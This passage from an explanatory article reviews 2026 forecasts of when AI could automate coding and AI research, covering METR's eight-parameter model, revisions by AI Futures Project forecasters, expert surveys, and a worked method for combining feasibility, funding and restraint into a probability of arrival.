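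Another reader objected that even a very large speed-up of human engineers doesn't show that AI can work without them. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable measure of how close it is to doing everything. That is plausible if the remaining human work keeps shrinking. But if a small part of it, such as deciding what to build, is much harder to automate, uplift could pass 20 while the company still needed some engineers.

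The remaining method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the forecasters guess would correspond to an automated coder. That revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. As with uplift, revenue could rise for reasons that have little to do with whether AI can work alone.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and the methods share a model of how effective compute grows. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his uplift numbers.

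### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 METR published an alternative with eight, which leaves out time horizons altogether. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 - f))^a × C^z × S^(1 - b)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of human research labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation gives how fast software improves. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so if f is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor, and if f is 99%, it gets 100 times as much. The exponents a and z determine how much adding labor and computing power speeds up improvement, and a higher b makes further improvements harder to find.

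The second equation gives the share of tasks automated at each level of effective compute, C × S. AI does half the tasks when effective compute equals E, and v determines how quickly the share rises after that. For the share to rise from half to 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). METR's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so this factor could be from about 1,000 to 240 million.

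Effective compute is growing fast enough that even these large increases could take only years. METR assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1,000 in 2.7 years and by a factor of 240 million in 7.5 years. The full model also includes feedback from automation, which speeds up progress, and an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power after 2029.

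The model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is in 2032. Several of its assumptions are deliberately cautious, including that AI never automates the last fraction of the work and that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially. According to METR's note, any sensible forecasting model should put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers no later than 2035, unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it.

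This is a large exception. A wall here means something like slower growth in computing and labor around 2030 with no new methods to make up for it, which would make the first premise, feasibility, false for the time being. A deliberate slowdown would make the third premise false. The model's inputs are educated guesses, and the model and write-up took only about 15 hours. It probably can't be tested on past data either, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. The model is therefore most useful for showing that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the most aggressive assumptions in the AI Futures Model.

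### How the dates moved in 2026

The table lists the main forecasts since the AI Futures Model came out. They concern different milestones, so the dates are not directly comparable.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| Before April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 |
| February 2026 | METR's model | Over 99% of AI research automated | Median 2032 |
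| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the AI Futures Project's update | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in April, mainly because METR's new measurements showed faster growth. According to the AI Futures Project, they cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They also gave some weight to Claude Code's rapid growth and to continued predictions from researchers at AI companies that AI research would be automated even sooner. In August, Halstead deliberately made his forecast less confident than the model's, which was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January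 2035.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive during 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than replace its team of AI researchers with the world's best human ones. This is a higher bar than an automated coder, because researchers also decide which experiments to run. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

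The group made the change because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's best guesses were a twofold speed-up, with about 80% of it due to AI. The group converted these into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8), which it considers five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. At the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.2. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warned that the modeling might contain errors but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

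By other measures, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. In August the group still considered AI's contribution to research to be much further behind than most other measures. Three months later, the same kind of measure was its main reason for expecting a superhuman researcher in 2027. AI research may really have accelerated in that time, but such a quick reversal also shows how poorly anyone could measure the speed-up.

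In less than a year, Lifland's forecast moved from early 2032 for an automated coder to 2027 for a harder milestone, a change of at least four years. Changing a forecast in response to strong new evidence is reasonable, but if one assessment of one company can move the date this far, another assessment could move it back.

### What expert surveys ask

Surveys of larger groups give much later dates, mostly because they ask about much more than programming. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding prediction record) in 2047. AI could replace programmers long before it met that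 definition, so these dates don't contradict a forecast of an automated coder around 2030.

The panel may also be too cautious. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmark scores have often risen faster than the amount of useful work AI does, so an expert who is wrong about benchmarks could still be right about occupations.

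AI Impacts' instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" has a similar effect to the AI Futures Project's condition. A respondent who expected a worldwide ban on AI that does every human task could still answer 2047, because the question is about when machines could do the work. People who quote that date as a prediction of what will happen therefore leave out the second and third premises.

### From a conditional date to a chance of arrival

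To turn such a forecast into a chance of arrival, a forecaster has to supply the missing premises. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an automated coder is feasible by a certain date. If it is feasible, there is a 90% chance that developers have kept paying for the work. If both are true, there is an 85% chance that no restraint delays the system past that date. These figures are only illustrations. The chance that the system arrives by then is:

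0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

Each later figure has to assume that the earlier premises are true, because the premises affect one another. Investors are more likely to keep paying if the technology is working. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being feasible, and the chance of continued funding is 90% if it is feasible but only 40% if it is not. The overall chance of continued funding is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Someone who multiplied by this 0.8 instead of 0.9 would count the technical difficulties twice, once as a reason the system might not be feasible and again as a reason investors might leave. The final result would be 54% instead of 61%.

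Estimates of restraint can lead to the opposite mistake. Governments have little reason to stop a system that doesn't work, so restraint is probably rarer when the system is infeasible. If the chance of no effective restraint were 95%, rather than 85%, whenever either of the first two premises was false, the overall chance would be about 88%. Using 88% instead of 85% would make arrival look slightly too likely, because the higher figure includes cases in which there was nothing to stop.

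Halstead's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The same adjustment, using the illustrative 0.9 and 0.85, lowers it to 46%, which makes arrival by that date slightly less likely than not. A short pause would lower the chance by less, because a system that was feasible in 2028 could be six months late and still arrive before 2030. The adjustment should therefore be small for dates well after the system is likely to be feasible, unless the restraint lasts for years.
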